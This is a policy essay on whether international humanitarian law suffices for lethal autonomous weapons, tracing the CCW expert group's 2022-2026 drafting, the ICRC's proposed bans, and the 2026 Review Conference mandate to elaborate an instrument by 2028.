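Austria's delegate told the September meeting that states needed legal clarity, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. Suppose two states buy the same loitering munition. One requires an operator to confirm every target, while the other considers laboratory tests, a target profile and a one-hour time limit to be enough control. Both say they comply with IHL, and no treaty specifies how much control a user must have. The looser practice could also spread, because customary law develops from what states do and accept as lawful.

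A sceptic can answer that states already interpret the rules on attacks differently, and that a treaty would add more vague words. Drafts that the ICRC supports would require a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and states could argue about "adequately" for as long as they have argued about "feasible". This is a good objection to a treaty written in general terms, but a much weaker one to a precise rule, such as a ban on target profiles that represent people. Austria's argument therefore supports specific rules more than it supports a treaty as such, and a binding text that merely repeated the general rules would change nothing for the two states in the example.

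Supporters of a treaty also fear that nobody will answer for unlawful deaths, which Human Rights Watch calls an accountability gap. The six governments responded in 2022 by restating that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that a state is responsible for what its forces do with any weapon. This fully answers the question of reparation but is less satisfying on criminal responsibility. One team may have trained the software, another approved it and a commander launched the weapon, all acting reasonably on the information they had.

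The same thing can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so autonomy would widen an existing gap rather than open a new one. Banning some weapons would not close that gap by itself, but a treaty could help by requiring states to make systems traceable, so that investigators have the records they need. Mexico's delegate regretted in September 2026 that the GGE's report was not stronger on this.

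### Objections that compliance would not answer

Human Rights Watch quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who divided the debate into two questions: whether autonomous weapons can target properly and, even if they can, whether machines should hold the power of life and death over people. A weapon that perfectly distinguished soldiers from civilians and recognised every surrender would settle only the first question.

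Human Rights Watch bases its answer on the Martens Clause, which refers to humanity and public conscience. In its view, the principles of humanity require respect for human dignity as well as for life. A machine cannot understand what a death means, so letting it choose whom to kill treats a person as an object. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because it concerns how the decision is made.

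Human Rights Watch cites opinion polls, open letters and government statements as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 55% opposed the trend toward autonomous weapons, as did 73% of the active-duty military personnel surveyed. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% were opposed. In Belgium in 2018, 60% wanted their government to support a ban and 23% did not. Most of these majorities are modest, and Human Rights Watch grants that the wording of a question can influence the answers. The polls are evidence of unease, but concluding that public conscience dictates a ban requires further argument.

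The United States rejected the legal part of the argument in 2015. Its delegation accepted that humanity and public conscience were relevant to discussing the ethics of automation in war, but said that the Martens Clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any ...". The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that when a rule of IHL is in doubt, lawyers should interpret it in line with humanity and public conscience. Human Rights Watch doesn't need to win this dispute, because it is asking for a new treaty. If the clause already made the weapons unlawful, a treaty would only confirm that. The argument works better as a reason for states to adopt a new law than as proof that existing law already prohibits the weapons.

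The dignity objection can also be challenged on other grounds. An artillery shell, like an autonomous weapon, does not understand death, and gunners give no individual consideration to the soldiers they shell, nor does the law require them to. Supporters of a ban can reply that the gunners chose to fire at those people at that time and place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that the people it attacks exist. Both positions are reasonable. But the principle that IHL applies fully does not answer the dignity objection, which would remain even if every attack complied with IHL.

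### Prohibiting some systems and restricting the rest

Most treaty proposals now follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable in any circumstances, and could use all others, such as systems that shoot down missiles, only within limits on matters like targets, area, duration and human supervision. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants two prohibitions, one on weapons that target people and another on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

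The two-tier approach falls short of the complete ban on weapons without meaningful human control that Human Rights Watch called for in 2018. Human Rights Watch argued that limits on where armies use these weapons would not stop the weapons from spreading to users with no regard for the law, and would not protect the dignity of enemy soldiers. The two-tier approach answers the objection about dignity only if its prohibitions cover weapons that target people.

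The ICRC tried to put that prohibition into the GGE's report. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August before the group's last session, it proposed two additions:

- A ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people.
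- A rule restricting the use of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks.

A munition that searches for tanks would satisfy both rules, even though a tank has a crew, because the munition's sensors respond to the vehicle. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a zone would break the first rule.

The ICRC gave three reasons for the ban on targeting people. First, it repeated its doubt that users could avoid a significant risk of violations in realistic combat. Second, it expected police and security forces to adopt the weapons in settings where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, it warned that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them, as has happened with other weapons. The last two reasons would apply even if armies used the weapons lawfully in war.

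The ICRC's example for the limit on objects is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but is back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes. The limit would reduce such errors, but it would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as one on a house that the enemy is using as a command post and that no civilian will enter.

### Restating the law and going beyond it

After the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, the Spanish and French delegates said that it followed the two-tier approach, while the Cuban delegate regretted that it did not. Their disagreement is understandable if they differ on whether an existing prohibition counts as a tier. The ICRC's representative told the same meeting that the report mostly restated general principles and rules of IHL, and called this a missed opportunity.

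The proposals in the debate differ in how far they would change what a state may lawfully do.

| Proposed rule | Relation to existing IHL | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | Restates it | Nothing in substance |
| No use where the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Restates it, in the ICRC's view | Names the problem for autonomous weapons |
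| Systems must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Makes it more specific | Gives engineers and reviewers something to test |
| Only military objectives by nature | Goes beyond it | Forbids some lawful attacks on objects |
| No targeting of people | Goes beyond it | Forbids some lawful attacks on combatants |

Much of the argument between the camps comes from mixing these up. When Russia's delegate says that existing law is sufficient, he rebuts the view that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but the ICRC does not hold that view. The ban it proposes on targeting people would be a new rule, adopted for reasons that IHL covers only in part or not at all. A government that opposes the ban has to argue that the rule is undesirable, perhaps because armies need sentry guns, and not just that the law already protects civilians.

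Supporters of a treaty make the opposite mistake when they argue for new prohibitions by describing attacks that would already be illegal. If a munition hits a crowded market because its user ignored the test results, the user has broken existing law, and the case calls for enforcement. It supports a new prohibition only if there is also reason to think a specific ban would be easier to obey or enforce than the general rule. There often is such a reason; for example, an inspector can check whether a target profile describes human beings far more easily than whether a commander took every feasible precaution.

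States can resist even a restatement of existing law. Brazil's delegate complained that the September report fell short of recognising the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Yet in 2022 the United States and its allies had written that developers must make effects possible to anticipate and control, as the law may require. Governments may accept a rule in general and still worry about what a particular wording will commit them to.

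### The precedents of blinding lasers and landmines

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that IHL and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, but does not call IHL sufficient. The next paragraph refers to "serious challenges". States have also acted before on the distinction between whether the law applies and whether it is sufficient.

IHL, including its ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, applied to blinding lasers before any treaty mentioned them. But lawyers disagreed about what that ban required, and in 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against soldiers was lawful. At a 1991 ICRC meeting of experts, the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that states could restrict a weapon for policy reasons, with particular regard to the Martens Clause. Other speakers said that weapons designed to blind were socially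 unacceptable. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol IV, which forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Russia and the United States later joined it.

The CCW's original mines protocol restricted the use of anti-personnel mines in 1980, and the parties tightened it in 1996. Many governments thought this inadequate and negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could block it. In the preamble, they based the ban on general principles of IHL, including distinction and the rule against unnecessary suffering. They treated the law's existing application to mines as a reason for a specific ban, whereas opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue from principle (a) that no new treaty is needed.

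The principle that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons does not imply that no new treaty is needed. It is harder to say whether the precedents support a treaty on these weapons.

Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, helps supporters of a new treaty because states adopted it before armed forces had fielded the weapons widely, despite uncertainty about the future. However, everyone knew what a blinding laser would do to an eye, and armed forces gave up little by renouncing it. Autonomy is a way of selecting targets that can be built into many kinds of weapon, and its effects depend on the software, the target and the surroundings. Armed forces already rely on it to defend ships against missiles. A ban as simple as Protocol IV would hardly work for all these weapons and uses.

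Mines are a closer match, because a mine also strikes whoever sets it off, without its user choosing the victim. The ICRC took the central phrase of its proposed ban from the Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The comparison is strongest for weapons that target people and of little use for those that target radars or warships. It is also imperfect because states banned mines after decades of civilian deaths and injuries, many of them years after the fighting had ended, and no comparable record exists for autonomous weapons. A loitering munition, unlike a mine, may stop working within hours.

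In September 2026, Singapore's delegate called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. The mine ban treaty partly supports this view. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Still, the treaty led its parties to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and several states outside it stopped exporting them. A treaty without the main military powers can therefore change what many armies do, but it would not directly restrain the states most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale.

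## How the principle was carried into draft rules, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 the GGE had several rival proposals for putting the guiding principles into practice, including the six governments' principles and good practices, and a roadmap from Argentina, the Philippines and others towards a new CCW protocol. The group could not choose between them by consensus, so it looked for points the proposals had in common.

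In its report of May 2023, the GGE again affirmed that IHL continues to apply fully to the potential development and use of autonomous weapons. This time it also concluded that states must not use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and that users need control over these weapons in order to comply. Where necessary, it said, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The group had dropped the phrase "human control" in 2019. It now agreed that control was needed, but not on what control consists of.

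According to Digital Watch, that November the CCW's parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so Austria and Russia could work on the same text without either giving up its position. From 2024 the chair, in den Bosch, kept the work in a rolling text, which he first compiled from states' proposals. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years.

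### The sentence on IHL

In the rolling text of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS shortened principle (a) to "IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS". The group dropped the word "potential", which had left open whether such weapons exist. It also dropped "all weapons systems", but two paragraphs earlier the text applies IHL to all weapons, past, present and future, "regardless of the technology used". That paragraph also limits IHL to armed conflict, which addresses Moyes's complaint that the 2019 wording seemed to cover police and border guards.

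The December text was a draft, and it opens with a note that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch removed the reference to technology. According to the United Nations transcript, he reasoned that not all rules are equally applicable, since some concern specific weapons and are irrelevant to others. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, does not cover a munition that carries no laser. His change is consistent with principle (a), because a rule can apply fully and still cover only specific weapons.

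When he presented the adopted report a week later, in den Bosch said it affirmed, among other things, that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. He did not quote the sentence, so his presentation does not show whether the report kept the word "fully".

### A description of the weapons

Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons need some description of them, although Principle (a) needed no definition. The December draft described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

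The group changed this before adopting it. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the final text of paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The paragraph describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be able to pick out and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

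Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, whether a system is covered depends on its capability, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base coverage on its purpose or primary function. A munition that can kill therefore remains an autonomous weapon even when an army uses it only against empty vehicles.

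In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". If personnel specify a category, such as a type of tank, and the system determines which tanks to attack, the description covers the system. A specific group is one that the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. This seems to imply that a munition sent against one known column of tanks could fall outside the description, even if its software picks the individual vehicle.

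Sari doubts that the new wording is as harmless as the chair suggested. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, the parts that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the paragraph could lead states to conduct Article 36 reviews of sensors that are not weapons. In den Bosch answered that the new phrase means the same as the old one and that delegations were less likely to interpret it in different ways.

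The description determines which weapons the other elements cover. It imposes no duty of its own, so it neither restates IHL nor adds to it.

### Prohibitions, and a paragraph that disappeared

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and both prohibitions restate existing law.

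Another prohibition covers autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The last four words tie it to duties states already have, but a commander still has a more specific question to answer before launch than under the general rules. In August 2026 the ICRC singled out this prohibition among the provisions it wanted states to keep. The wording of the prohibitions evidently changed after December, since Türkiye's delegate listed the two paragraphs that had contained the main prohibitions among the paragraphs phrased with "must".

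One paragraph of the December draft went beyond existing law for most states. Under it, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. Such a ban would have given the word "development" in principle (a) much more practical effect.

In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. He added that the subject might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risks of transferring such weapons.

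Austria's delegate complained more broadly the following week, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, "with important paragraphs deleted", and that a few delegations, which he did not name, had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The chair's account confirms that the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was deleted in the final week. Several governments were nevertheless content with the shorter text. The British delegate found it clearer and more concise, and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland, which had wanted more, called it a possible "landing zone" and warned against further cuts.

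Supporters of a treaty did not abandon the text after the deletions. Austria still wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for starting negotiations.

### Human judgement and control

Under principle (c) of 2019, "human–machine interaction" should ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. The December 2025 draft states more directly that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for that purpose. In den Bosch said the adopted report contains a requirement for control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

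No general IHL treaty contains such a requirement in those words. States that oppose new rules can accept it as a restatement of existing law by reading it as requiring only the control users need to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Türkiye put that reading on record.

The measures listed under the requirement are more specific than existing law. In the December draft, states "should":

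- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This list would turn several sensible precautions into expected practice for the commander who wants to send munitions to search a road for three hours. The draft contains no figures, so she could not use it to determine whether three hours is too long. Because the draft uses "should", a state could leave out a measure without breaking a rule, unless IHL already required it in the circumstances.

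Delegations treated these paragraphs as a package, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, moved their discussion to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. The US delegate had asked that afternoon for the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear where it was describing something other than law. The United States therefore treated the choice between "must" and "should" as a question about what the law already is, though a government that wants a treaty can also base that choice on what it thinks the law ought to become.

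### Testing and accountability

Most of the December draft's provisions on testing add to IHL, but they are only recommendations. The draft recommends that states test the weapons in realistic simulations of their use, train commanders and operators, and reduce both data-set bias and automation bias. IHL does not explicitly require any of these steps, although a commander can hardly take feasible precautions with a weapon whose performance nobody has measured.

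In September, Robert in den Bosch made one of these provisions less demanding. He argued that states should ensure that a system can be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. A manufacturer could largely meet the revised standard with good manuals and explainable software, even if a particular officer had not learned how the weapon behaves in fog.

The provision on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. In December it was among the things states "should" do. By the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was treating it as a "must" paragraph, and she reserved her country's position on it for that reason. The provision restates Article 36 for parties to Additional Protocol I, but it might look like a new duty to other states.

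On accountability, the December draft mostly restates the law. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and states must prevent and suppress violations. The draft adds that states should provide interfaces that operators can understand. It also requires internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that "may involve violations", which is wider than the customary duty to investigate alleged war crimes. In September, Robert in den Bosch cut back one paragraph near the end of the text so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters.

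### How many states wanted a treaty

After the adoption, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the total number of parties to the CCW, so readers can infer little from it about how many liked the text or wanted a treaty.

Other counts address that question more directly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces support for negotiating on the rolling text from a joint statement that Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the more than 70 states that had taken this position by August 2026. Its later tally, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, dates from the middle of the Review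 Conference.

The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour, 5 voted against, including Russia and the United States, and 8 abstained. In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

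| When | States | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Countries in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text |
| November 2025 | 156 | Votes for the resolution in the First Committee |
| August–September 2026 | Over 70 | States ready to negotiate on the GGE's elements |
| Autumn 2026 | 163 | Votes for the resolution in the First Committee |
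| November 2026 | 98 | States that support a legally binding instrument |

Voting for the resolution is weaker evidence that a state supports a treaty than being one of the 98. In the 2025 text, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances. A government can vote for both statements and still prefer guidelines to a treaty. The 98 are also not enough for the CCW, which decides by consensus. Even if all of them were parties, any one of the other 30 could have blocked a decision.

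### The bargaining in November

The GGE's mandate ended with its report, so the talks could continue only if the Review Conference agreed on a new mandate. The group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for the subject, had called the GGE's outcome a solid foundation for future work under the CCW in September.

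Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. The United States instead proposed that states spend five years discussing non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Russia, which wanted a new mandate to cover only further discussion, held up the first day of the conference by objecting to the agenda. Its objections to the rules of procedure then forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

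Some European governments had stressed continuity more than the form of the result. In September Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and still allow meaningful progress within the CCW. France had told the GGE that the elements were not a treaty but contained the core of what was needed and could be refined later. Years earlier, France and Germany had jointly presented the guiding principles as a political declaration.

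The conference closed after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, when the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Diplomats told Reuters that negotiators had spent hours that night on a few words.

The two-year period is much closer to the ICRC's timetable than to the five years that the United States proposed. The mandate leaves the instrument's legal force open, although supporters of a treaty wanted a commitment to one and the United States wanted only voluntary guidelines. The parties had reached the same compromise in 2023, when they asked for elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The new task covers the instrument itself, not only its elements.

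Any party could have blocked even this result, but both camps had reasons not to. Russia regards the CCW as the best forum and had called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. A collapse of the talks would have strengthened the case for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. Supporters of a treaty would also have lost talks that include the main military powers. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".
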